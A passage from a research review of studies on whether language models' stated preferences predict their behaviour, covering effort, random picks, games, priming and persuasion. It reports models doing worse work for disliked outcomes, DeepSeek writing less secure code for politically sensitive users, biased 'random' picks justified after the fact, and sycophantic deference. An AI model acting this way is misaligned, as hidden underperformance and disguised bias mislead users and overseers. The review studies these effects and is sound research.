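|---|---|---|
| A | No significant relationship | Never refused |
| B | 0.55 | Never refused |
| C | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | No significant relationship | 0.23, not significant |

The differences in accuracy for B and C were tiny, even though the correlations look large. Model C answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 questions in 9,427. Each entity's score averages thousands of answers to the same questions, so even a very small effect can produce a large correlation.

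Model D showed the opposite pattern, doing slightly worse and refusing more often when a preferred entity would benefit. The correlation between its preferences and its accuracy did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance, but it was significantly negative on a smaller set of 3,270 questions.

In the last test, the models worked as agents that could search the web and run code. Slama and colleagues gave them 53 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 16 hacking challenges from another benchmark, Cybench. Success would again benefit a named entity, either one of the model's five favourites or one of its five least favourites. No model did significantly better for its favourites.

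These tests could easily have missed a small effect. Each model made 1,325 attempts at the GAIA tasks for its favourites and 1,325 for the others. If a model succeeded half the time and the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points. For Cybench, with 400 attempts for each group, it would be about 7 points. Model C's advantage on the reading questions was only 0.6 points, so the null result doesn't show that preferences matter less in agentic work than in reading.

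### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a larger effect in writing, where quality can vary more than it does on yes-or-no questions. They first had seven models choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, people from different countries, or animals of different species, and adopting political policies. They fitted a scale of preferences to some of the choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and area.

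The models then wrote persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, incident reports, and translations from Chinese into English. The researchers told each model that its entry was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. They then compared pairs of entries whose prompts differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's preferences in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges, who couldn't see the outcomes, picked the better entry in each pair.

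In 8,400 comparisons, work done for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. No model did clearly better work for preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. Three other changes to the prompt did affect quality.

| Entry counted as the winner | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Prompt with a direct request for great effort, against one without | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
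| Model described as a "world-class" writer or translator, against a "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The confidence interval is consistent with a small effect of preference, up to 3.6 points above an even split, which would be less than a seventh of the effect of asking for effort. Asking for effort also made the incident reports about 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words.

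The high win rate for effort shows that the models weren't already writing as well as they could. Giving them time to reason before writing essays made no difference. Pairs with a larger gap in fitted preference did not have higher win rates, which counts against the intensity claim for this kind of work.

One point at the extreme end of that comparison did show an advantage for preferred outcomes. *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the research, reports that the advantage came entirely from political policies, apparently because the model did poor work for policies it disliked. It did no better work for policies it liked than when no outcome was stated. Together with the result for harmful outcomes, this suggests that dislike may reduce effort even if liking does not increase it.

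It was also rather implausible that an essay competition's prize would save a thousand lives. A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell that the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes changed the models' work in the same scenario, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The first point is weaker than it seems, because one of the harmful outcomes was funding for bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, and training may have taught models to respond badly to any such text, whether or not they believe the money exists.

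### When the task changes as well as the preference

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that models do try harder at what they like. Five older models, including GPT-4o, rated their motivation to do each of about 1,300 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two ratings of the same tasks.

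In separate sessions, the models chose one task from each pair and expected to carry it out. They tended to choose the task they had rated higher. In the model with the weakest relationship between ratings and choices, a 50-point gap in ratings would give the higher-rated task about a 69% chance of being chosen. Ratings also correlated with an AI judge's scores for overall performance (0.33) and effort (0.31), and more weakly with response length (0.18).

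But the tasks differed. A model may give a low rating to counting from one to a billion because the task is tedious or impossible, and its attempt will score badly for the same reason. Zhou and Ackerman's team similarly say in their post that a rating of motivation may partly be a prediction of how well the model will do. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only who or what would benefit.

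Nahum and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they kept the tasks the same and added a sentence meant to raise or lower motivation. Describing the task as futile or meaningless reliably reduced effort and performance. Encouragement, promises of money and similar additions raised the models' motivation ratings but had mixed effects on their work. The drop in effort isn't clear evidence of motivation, though, because the futility prompt included the words "no point in trying hard", which a model could have followed as an instruction.

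### Biased random picks

Preferences can also influence a choice when the user has asked the model to ignore them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100 by how much they liked each one. In a new conversation, a group of friends who couldn't decide between two of the activities asked the model to pick one completely at random. The researchers ran 10,000 such pairings and correlated each activity's rating with how often the model picked it.

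For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the correlation was 0.82 without tools. It fell to 0.53 when the model could use a tool that returned the current time to a fraction of a second, and to 0.14 when it could use a tool that flipped a coin. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.61 without tools and close to zero with the coin-flipping tool.

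The models could have used the time tool to choose fairly by deciding in advance that an even last digit meant the first activity and an odd one meant the second, but they often settled on a rule only after seeing the time. Claude Opus 4.7 rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and an evening at a nightclub at 20.5. It let an even number stand for the first option when that led to the mountain, but used a different rule when that one would have led to the nightclub. A coin leaves less room to choose the rule afterwards, because people nearly always match heads to the first option and tails to the second.

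The models may have been picking what they thought would be good for the friends, so Betley and colleagues also asked them how much each activity would benefit the user. These ratings were closely related to the models' own liking, so the researchers measured how well each predicted the picks with the other held constant. With the time tool, GPT-5.5's liking predicted its picks (0.35), but its judgment of benefit did not (−0.01). Without tools, both did (0.49 for liking and 0.40 for benefit). For Claude Opus 4.8 without tools, perceived benefit predicted the picks better than liking did (0.35 compared with 0.14). At least some of the bias may therefore be misplaced helpfulness.

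### Trying again when a payment fails

In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found a link between preference and effort, which seems to contradict Zhou and Ackerman. They told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a recipient, using a payment tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before it stopped. They also asked how much the model favored a $10 donation to each recipient. Models made more attempts for recipients they favored, with a correlation of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

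The evidence is weaker than Zhou and Ackerman's. Each correlation rests on only about fifteen recipients, so a correlation of 0.42 could easily be due to chance. Gemini's figure is also distorted because the researchers capped attempts at 300 turns, which cut off about one in eight of Gemini's runs, mostly for the recipients it tried hardest to pay.

The two findings may also be compatible. A payment attempt directly serves the preferred outcome, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition that might lead to it. The experiments also used different models, and one measured persistence while the other measured quality.

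Dislike of some recipients could explain both results. The recipients included political parties and campaigns as well as charities, and some models refused to pay certain recipients. Betley and colleagues left out these refusals, but a model that is reluctant to pay someone might agree and then give up after one or two errors. If so, the correlation would come mainly from low effort for disliked recipients, as in Zhou and Ackerman's results for harmful outcomes. Comparing liked recipients with neutral ones would show whether liking a recipient increases effort.

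One detail suggests that it might. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini tried most often when they could choose the recipient, more often than when the researchers assigned them the same recipients. GPT-5.5 did not show this pattern.

### From elicited preferences to games

Elicited preferences can also fail to predict choices in situations with clear rewards. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gave three open models 15 sets of choices, most of them established tests from behavioural economics, such as dividing money between oneself and another person. The models then played three games in which a player's earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings or with the environment.

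The researchers described each model's preferences with a formula that weighs money, inequality and the environment. The part concerning money is

value = (1 − a)X + aY

where X is what the model earns, Y is what its partner earns, and a is altruism, from 0 to 1. In one of the games, players could contribute tokens to a shared fund. Suppose that each token contributed costs the model 0.4 after its own share of the return, and gives the partner 0.8. With a = 0.5, contributing a token is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the model should contribute. With a = 0, it is worth −0.4, so the model should keep the token.

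In the economic tests, all three models had an altruism of about 0.5, but in every game it was close to 0. They also gave the environment less weight in the games. Preferences from the tests therefore predicted that the models would earn less than they did. This was true even in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation.

Behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in another better than the tests did. Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 sets of instructions about what to value, such as caring only about the environment, and estimated their preferences separately in each game. The weights on money and the environment estimated from one game matched those from another more closely than the weights estimated from the tests did. Preferences fitted to one game, together with a measure of how consistently the model acted on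 them, also predicted individual choices in the other games, usually at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly.

The models therefore played these games in fairly stable ways that the economic tests didn't reveal. One possible reason is that a game prompts a model to try to score well, while a question about dividing money prompts it to be fair. The study can't confirm this because it described each game in only one way.

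### Why preferences predict some behaviour and not other behaviour

Consistency can't explain why preferences predicted donation advice but barely affected reading accuracy, because Slama and colleagues used the same preferences for both. It can't explain the differences between models either, since C and D had almost equally consistent preferences but opposite results on the reading questions. The next table compares the experiments on two other features, though the ratings are necessarily rough.

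| Behaviour | Similarity to the preference question | Room for discretion | Link with preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to support (Slama and colleagues) | High | High | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Refusal to give that advice (Slama and colleagues) | Moderate | High | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Random pick by GPT-5.5 without tools (Betley and colleagues) | High | High | 0.82 |
| The same pick with a coin (Betley and colleagues) | High | Low | 0.14 |
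| Repeated attempts at a payment (Betley and colleagues) | Low | High | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Accuracy on reading questions (Slama and colleagues) | Low | Low | Under 1 percentage point |
| Quality of writing (Zhou and Ackerman) | Low | High | 51.2% of comparisons, where 50% is chance |

Similarity between the question and the task explains much of the pattern. Preferences predicted behaviour best when models chose again between the same two things. The correlation was lower when models divided money among many entities, and preferences had hardly any effect when models answered reading questions or wrote essays. Studies of people similarly found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when the question was about the act itself.

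The results from the games fit this explanation too. The game in which players pay to avoid a shared loss best predicted the other two. Abels and colleagues suggest this is because it has features in common with both.

But similarity can't explain why a coin nearly removed the bias in GPT-5.5's picks, because the activities, the request and the form of the answer stayed the same. The experiment changed only the model's freedom to choose, which makes it the best evidence that discretion matters.

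Another experiment by Betley and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They asked coding agents to pick the best of several answers, each labelled with the model that had supposedly written it. The agents favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models and, to some extent, from their own developer's models. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, removed the bias.

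Discretion alone isn't enough for preferences to affect a model's work, however. Zhou and Ackerman's models were free to write better or worse, but they didn't write better for outcomes they preferred. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when they work for a user. Asking for more effort would still improve the work, because models are also trained to follow instructions. Slama and colleagues also raise the possibility that a preference is only a learned association, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to affect behaviour.

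The remaining explanation is that quality can't vary much. This could account for some of the weak results on reading questions, which models answered correctly about 89% of the time. *Do LLMs have desires* reports that even a strong request for effort didn't raise scores on difficult tests of science, mathematics and programming, so we wouldn't expect preferences to raise them either. But a limit on how well models can do wouldn't prevent them from doing worse when working toward an outcome they disliked. It also can't explain the writing results, where effort prompts and harmful outcomes both changed quality.

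The quality of the code a model writes can apparently also depend on who will use it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. The model wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when it was given no context, and 27.2% of the time when it was told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

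This was the largest increase among about 120 variations, so chance probably exaggerates it, and part of it may come from the mention of a control system. Several other mentions of groups politically sensitive in China also led to significantly less secure code. CrowdStrike, a security company, suggests that training may have linked these groups with negative qualities. The study shows that code quality can vary with the beneficiary, but it doesn't show that a stated preference would predict how, because CrowdStrike didn't measure the model's preferences.

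Most of the results fit an explanation that combines similarity and discretion. Preferences have a large effect when a model can choose freely between the options it rated, but little effect when its task is to do good work. The payment experiment is the main exception. If its result replicates with more recipients, it would show that preferences can affect effort in a task that looks nothing like a rating scale.

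### What these studies leave untested

All these experiments measure what a model prefers, or how much, but not how firmly it holds the preference, so they cover S and B in the earlier equation but not C. Slama and colleagues report consistency only for each model as a whole, and the values, 0.91 to 0.92, have almost no variation to compare with behaviour. The preferences are also mostly for particular entities, activities or outcomes, which makes them closer to attitudes than to general values such as honesty.

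Testing the moderation claim would require a consistency score for each entity. Slama and colleagues asked about every pair five times, so they could calculate this score from how often a model changed its answer on pairs that included that entity. They would need to compare entities with similar ratings to separate consistency from extremity.

The choice of behaviour also matters. Donation advice is so close to the original question that almost any preference will predict it, and accuracy on reading questions varies too little to show much. Refusals and repeated payment attempts would be more informative, because they vary widely and aren't just restatements of the model's preference.

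## Experiments that separate the question from the behaviour

If a model answers a questionnaire about its values and then does a behavioural task in the same conversation, its answers stay in its context and can affect what it does. Researchers can prevent this by using separate conversations, and can measure the effect by running the tests both ways and comparing the results.

### How an earlier answer affects a later one

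*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) measured how seeing their first answer affects whether models change it. The models answered a question, received advice about it, and answered again. They changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see it and 33.2% when they could not. They changed more often when the displayed answer was wrong, so they weren't simply copying it.

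*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that the size of this effect depends on the model, the release and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it from every other result.

There are two possible explanations for a match between a statement and a behaviour within one conversation, which Kocielnik and colleagues call priming and common cause. In *priming*, the text of the questionnaire influences the behaviour that follows. A *common cause*, such as training, precedes both the statement and the behaviour and shapes both. If training has made a model cautious, the model should describe itself as cautious and play a card game cautiously, even in separate conversations. Another model might play cautiously only after answering questions about caution. Separating the conversations removes the priming but leaves the common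 causes, so a link that survives still doesn't show that the statement causes the behaviour.

### Four tasks and two questionnaires

Kocielnik and colleagues made this comparison with 11 models. In each task, a model rated two policies and then had a chance to act on them.

| Task | What the model did | Policies it rated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over in each of 20 rounds, knowing that a losing card would wipe out the round's gains | Avoiding losses; seeking gains |
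| Sycophancy | Judged 52 moral dilemmas, and judged each again after a user suggested the opposite answer | Independent judgement; deferring when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answered 30 factual questions and rated its confidence in each answer twice | Calibrated confidence; stable confidence |
| Implicit bias | Sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups | Unbiased sorting; fast, intuitive sorting |

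The main questionnaire came from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control, and that the intention predicts what they do. Each item names the exact behaviour, for example whether the model intends to avoid losses consistently over the next 20 rounds. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The second questionnaire measured the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with general items, such as whether the model is talkative. Even in people, the correlation between these traits and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20.

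To measure a correlation within each model, Kocielnik and colleagues varied the conditions it ran under, combining three temperatures, three random seeds and three short system prompts into 27 settings. Testing two policies per setting gave about 54 observations per model for each task. They correlated each model's ratings of the policies with how closely its behaviour followed them, then averaged the correlations across models.

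In the separate version, the behavioural task began in a new conversation with the same settings. The two conversations shared at most a generic system prompt, such as an instruction to be helpful.

### Which links survived

Within one conversation, the planned-behaviour questionnaire predicted behaviour on the three voluntary tasks (risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty) with an average correlation of 0.40, close to the human figure. The correlation for the Big Five never exceeded 0.07 on these tasks. The next table shows the results when the researchers put the questionnaires and the tasks in separate conversations. The stability columns give the correlation between a model's scores in the two versions of the experiment.

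| Task | Link in one conversation | Link in separate conversations | Stability of self-reports | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Most of the link for honesty remained, but the link for sycophancy disappeared. The link for risk-taking was weak throughout, and its decline could be due to chance.

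Across all four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations. Between the single conversation and the separate ones, the link fell from 0.75 to 0.65 in Claude 4.5 Haiku but rose from 0.38 to 0.66 in Llama 3.3 70B, so priming may sometimes hide a link as well as create one. Qwen3 235B had one of the strongest links in a single conversation, at 0.72, but it fell to −0.14 in separate ones.

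The models described their sycophancy slightly more consistently than their implicit bias, but only the implicit-bias link survived. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more stable statements were better guides to behaviour. The stability of behaviour fits the results better. Ranking the four tasks by how stable the behaviour was gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their links in separate conversations, ignoring whether the links are positive or negative.

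But the stability of the self-reports is not comparable to the stability of the behaviour. The questionnaire came first in both versions, so the self-reports came from nearly identical conversations. The behaviour followed the questionnaire in one version and came without it in the other. Low stability of behaviour therefore means that the questionnaire changed what the model did, which largely restates the finding that the link between self-reports and behaviour depended on priming.

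### How much the questionnaire changed behaviour

On the sycophancy task, the models gave way to the user in 55% of dilemmas when they had not seen a questionnaire. After rating independent judgement, they gave way in 0%. Even after rating deference, they gave way in only 43%. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 changed most. They usually gave way in a fresh conversation, but almost never did after the questions about independence. A safety test that asked about sycophancy and then measured it in the same conversation would make these models look much more independent than their users would find them.

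The Big Five questionnaire also changed behaviour, although it mentions neither policy. After it, the models gave way in 17% of dilemmas, and in the card game they turned over 13.2 cards per round, compared with 8.9 in a fresh conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering questions about oneself brings traits and values into the context. They compared only these two questionnaires, so a long list of unrelated questions might have had a similar effect.

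The model's own answers may also matter less than the wording of the questions. On the sycophancy task, switching the policy in the questionnaire changed behaviour about eight times as much as it changed the ratings, measured in standard deviations. The model might therefore be adopting the policy it has just read about, whatever rating it gave. Researchers could test this by keeping the questions in the conversation but replacing the model's ratings with different ones. If behaviour followed the altered ratings, that would show that the ratings themselves have an effect.

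### What the correlations measure

For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the observations form two clusters, one for each policy. The correlations, including the 0.53 for honesty, mostly reflect whether the policy a model rates higher is also the one its behaviour fits better, not how strongly the model endorses it. Stronger endorsement of the same policy went with following it more closely only in the card game.

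Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a model that prefers one policy by a wider margin also changes its behaviour more. Within each setting of the single-conversation experiment, they subtracted one policy's scores from the other's. This raised the correlation for risk-taking from 0.22 to 0.46 but lowered it for sycophancy from 0.47 to −0.02. The sycophancy result therefore does not support the intensity claim, even within one conversation.

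The same scoring helps explain the negative link for implicit bias. Suppose a model rates unbiased sorting at 6 and intuitive sorting at 3, then sorts the words along stereotyped lines every time. Its behaviour fits the policy it rated lower, so the correlation is strongly negative. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who show more bias when they try to suppress it. But in the subtraction check, models that preferred unbiased sorting by a wider margin were only slightly more biased (0.16). The simpler explanation is that the models endorsed one policy and consistently followed the other.

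The link for honesty is also less secure than it looks. Three models had correlations of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.97 in separate conversations, but seven of the others had 0.15 or less, so the average of 0.53 doesn't describe a typical model well. A model could also follow both honesty policies, by reporting calibrated confidence and keeping it stable, so it's unclear what a preference for one over the other should predict. And "honesty" here means accurate confidence in factual answers, which is narrower than telling users unwelcome truths.

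### Making the statements more stable

Kocielnik and colleagues also tried to strengthen the link by giving each model a *persona*, a short description of a character to play. They used 30, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The persona appeared in both conversations, so it could have influenced the statement as well as the behaviour.

The personas made self-reports more stable. For intentions, the correlation between the two versions rose from 0.53 to 0.67. But the nine models that had no positive link in separate conversations still had none with personas. The link weakened in the two models that did have one, from 0.65 to 0.40 in Claude 4.5 Haiku and from 0.66 to 0.50 in Llama 3.3 70B.

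This is some of the best evidence against treating stable self-reports as a sign of attitude strength, because the researchers raised stability and then checked whether the self-reports predicted behaviour any better. But besides adding personas, Kocielnik and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.2, whereas the earlier settings went up to 0.9, and a lower temperature alone would make answers steadier. A discus thrower also has no obvious reason to defer more or less than a bus driver, so it isn't surprising that the personas did little to align behaviour with the self-reports.

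*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) had already tested personas that were relevant to the behaviour. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness, but had little or inconsistent effect on how often they gave way to a user. A persona with strong self-control raised self-reported self-control without reliably changing risk-taking. Personas can therefore fail to change behaviour even when they are relevant to it.

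### Broad traits in separate conversations

In their main experiment, Han and colleagues tested whether personality questionnaires predict behaviour in 12 instruction-trained models, using similar tasks and 27 settings per model. The models answered the questionnaires and did the tasks in separate conversations. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B did better, with 82% of its associations in that direction.

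The broad questions in this design could explain the poor prediction, and so could the model's inability to see its answers when it acted. Separating the questions from the behaviour can't be the whole explanation, because in the later experiment the Big Five failed to predict behaviour even within one conversation. That experiment doesn't show that specific questions solve the problem, because the planned-behaviour questionnaire had the advantage of naming two policies that the model could then follow. Taubenfeld and colleagues also found poor prediction when they built scenarios directly from the statements that models had rated.

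Han and colleagues found that instruction training reduced variation in the self-reported Big Five scores of six small models by 40%. They tested behaviour only after this training, so the study can't show whether the self-reports predicted behaviour better once they were steadier.

### When the answers stay in a shared history

In *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, Chen, Yu and Hu (2026) gave ten models questionnaires on privacy, on helping others and on sharing personal data to protect public health. They included each model's average scores from one questionnaire in the prompt for the next. They expected concern for privacy to reduce acceptance of data sharing, and helpfulness to increase it, as in people.

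They scored each model on six such relationships:

loss = −ln Φ(a × z)

Here z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a is +1 or −1 for the expected direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An effect two standard errors in the expected direction gives a loss of 0.02, no effect gives 0.69, and an effect two standard errors in the wrong direction gives 3.8. The average loss was 0.11 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Llama 3 70B, but 2.27 for Mistral 7B and 4.91 for Qwen3 14B. For GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, the answers varied too little or were too closely correlated to estimate the relationships.

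The results depended on the order of the questionnaires. When the questions about data sharing came first, GPT-4o's loss rose to 1.09 or 1.55, depending on the order of the other two. Its good score therefore relied on having its answers about values in context when it answered about data sharing.

The design makes priming almost unavoidable. Each model answered the same questions 100 times with identical wording and settings, so a chance difference in one run, such as reporting more concern for privacy, could affect the model's later answers only through the scores passed to the next prompt. In separate conversations, we would expect no correlation between runs, even in a model whose values and actions agreed perfectly.

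The "action" was another questionnaire, with items such as whether the model would install an app that tracks its movements. Chen and colleagues asked some questions without any shared history, but only to check whether the answers were stable. The study therefore shows how some stated values relate to other statements, but doesn't test whether either predicts enacted values.

### What four tasks can support

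The sycophancy task is enough to show that a link within one conversation may not carry over to another. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule about which links carry over. Any given order of four tasks has a 1 in 24 chance of arising at random, so the match between stable behaviour and links that carry over could easily be a coincidence. The tasks also differ in much besides stability, including how they measure behaviour and whether the two policies are opposites.

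Four tasks are also too few to test the moderation claim properly, since a proper test would require many values within each model. Using different values would also provide the variation that identical runs lack, because a model's statements about honesty, privacy and tradition, and its behaviour, can differ for reasons that exist before any conversation starts.

Kocielnik and colleagues could run a better, though still limited, test with their existing data. They have a measure of self-report stability for each model on each task, which gives up to 44 combinations to compare instead of four averages. They could check whether the combinations with more stable self-reports also show stronger positive links between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. They would need to control for the spread of the ratings, because a wider spread can raise both correlations.

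## Persuasion experiments: which stated values survive counter-argument

People's strong attitudes resist persuasion, so one way to measure how firmly a language model holds a value is to argue against that value. A value the model still states after ten objections seems stronger than one it drops after the first. This test can mislead, because models sometimes change their answers for good reasons and sometimes defend positions they never held.

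### Measuring resistance

The researcher asks for the model's position, adds something against it to the conversation, and asks again. The addition may be an argument, a bare statement of disagreement, or a report that most others answered differently. The simplest measure is how often the answer changes. When token probabilities are available, a finer measure is the change in the probability of the initial answer, and of the target answer that the opposition favours:

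ΔP(initial) = P_after(initial) − P_before(initial)

ΔP(target) = P_after(target) − P_before(target)

Suppose a model rates how acceptable it is to break a promise to prevent serious harm, on a scale from 1 to 7. At first, it gives 5 a probability of 0.80 and 2 a probability of 0.01. After a user argues for 2, the probabilities are 0.50 for 5, 0.30 for 4 and 0.05 for 2. The most likely answer is still 5, so the model would appear completely resistant if we only counted changed answers. But ΔP(initial) is −0.30, while ΔP(target) is only 0.04, because the model moved towards the user's position without adopting it.

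### Reasons and pressure

Suppose a model advises a user to tell a friend that his novel is dull. If the user replies that the friend's wife has just died, and the model changes its advice, it has responded to a new fact and may value honesty as much as before. If the user replies only "I disagree", and the model still changes its advice, the change clearly points to a weak attitude, because the model had nothing new to consider.

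Disagreement can itself be evidence, however. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) use a distinction that the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew in 1955 between informational influence, where people follow others because the others may know better, and normative influence, where they go along to fit in. A model has some reason to reconsider if ten people disagree with it about the length of a river, but less if they disagree about a moral priority, which no one can look up.

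A model may also treat disagreement as an instruction to answer differently. In that case, the change in its answer reflects its training to follow users and may be weak evidence about the value.

### Arguments for nearby and distant positions

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) is the most detailed study of resistance to persuasion on moral questions. Wang and Koch asked eight models to rate 78 moral dilemmas from 1 (strong preference for one option) to 7 (strong preference for the opposite option). They read the probability of each rating directly, except for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which they sampled twenty replies.

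In the first experiment, each model received a reminder of its answer and an argument for a position one to six points away. Most models moved a larger share of the way towards nearby positions than towards distant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 46% of the gap when the position was at most two points away, and 12% when it was at least four points away. For GPT-4o the figures were 31% and 7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the opposite pattern, with 4% and 28%.

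Wang and Koch compare this to people's "latitude of acceptance", the range of views around their own that they are willing to accommodate. But measuring movement as a percentage of the gap exaggerates the difference. Closing 46% of a two-point gap moves the average answer by 0.9 points, and closing 12% of a five-point gap moves it by 0.6.

Distance also depends partly on extremity, since an argument can be six points away only if the model started at one end of the scale. When the analysis controlled for extremity, distant targets still gained less probability than near ones in seven of the eight models, significantly so in five. Adjusting for another model's ratings of how persuasive each argument was changed the effect by at most 19%, so weaker arguments for distant positions don't seem to explain it.

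### Planted answers

In the second experiment, Wang and Koch planted a position the model had not favoured, without any argument for it. Some prompts presented it as the model's own previous answer, and others as the answer of the user or of another AI. Another version told the model to consider the position when answering. The table shows how often the planted position became more probable than the model's original favourite.

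| Model | Model's own answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer | Instruction to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

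GPT-5.4 looks very firm in the first three columns but very easy to sway in the last, probably because it treated the instruction as a request to adopt the position. A researcher who used only that wording would conclude that GPT-5.4 holds almost no moral views firmly.

No model followed the user's supposed answer more often than its own. In GPT-4o, much of the effect came from the word "your". On 20 of the dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted position 81% of the time when the prompt mentioned "your previous answer", compared with 11% when it mentioned only "an earlier response". A statement in the context can therefore shape a model's later answer even if the model never made that statement.

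Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original favourite, while repeating the prompt line that had led it to adopt a different position. GPT-4o kept 26% of the positions it had adopted this way, GPT-5.4 kept 27%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 47% and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. The models had favoured none of these positions beforehand. A line in the prompt can evidently make a stated position survive a counter-argument, so survival alone is weak evidence of a strong value.

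Wang and Koch link the newer models' resistance to planted answers with training against sycophancy. Such training could make a model less likely to change any of its answers, including trivial ones. Researchers can avoid mistaking this general resistance for the strength of a particular value by comparing values within one model.

### Majorities with and without arguments

In the third experiment, seven of the models each answered a dilemma, read arguments from three copies of themselves, and answered again. Wang and Koch had assigned the copies to argue for or against the first answer. They counted a model as conforming if the probability of its first answer was below 0.5 the second time.

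| Model | Three supporters | One supporter, two opponents | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 3% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 9% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 19% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5% | 2% | 14% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17% | 9% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 56% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 35% | 85% | 93% |

A single supporter made a large difference to the five more capable models. The psychologist Solomon Asch found the same in people, who often went along with a unanimous group but resisted when one other person dissented. In the experiment with models, though, the supporter also gave an argument, so the models may have been responding to that argument rather than to having someone on their side.

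The first column shows a problem with the measure, because GPT-4o "conformed" more often when all three peers supported it than when two opposed it. A supporter could favour the same side but argue for a different point on the scale, so some of these cases may be small adjustments.

Telling a model how many peers disagree, without giving their arguments, isolates peer pressure better. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered yes or no to a question, and what share of its ten peers had answered the opposite. Its answers barely changed when few peers disagreed, then switched sharply once disagreement passed a threshold. GPT-4o-mini switched when only about 40–50% of its peers disagreed.

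The threshold depended on the question and on the direction of the change. When Gemini was asked what it valued about green energy, 85% disagreement turned a yes into a no half the time, but only 63% was needed to turn a no into a yes. For questions about its feelings, the figures were 63% and 93%. On average across question types, it took more disagreement to overturn a yes on green energy (74%) than on responsible AI (70%) or mandatory vaccination (64%).

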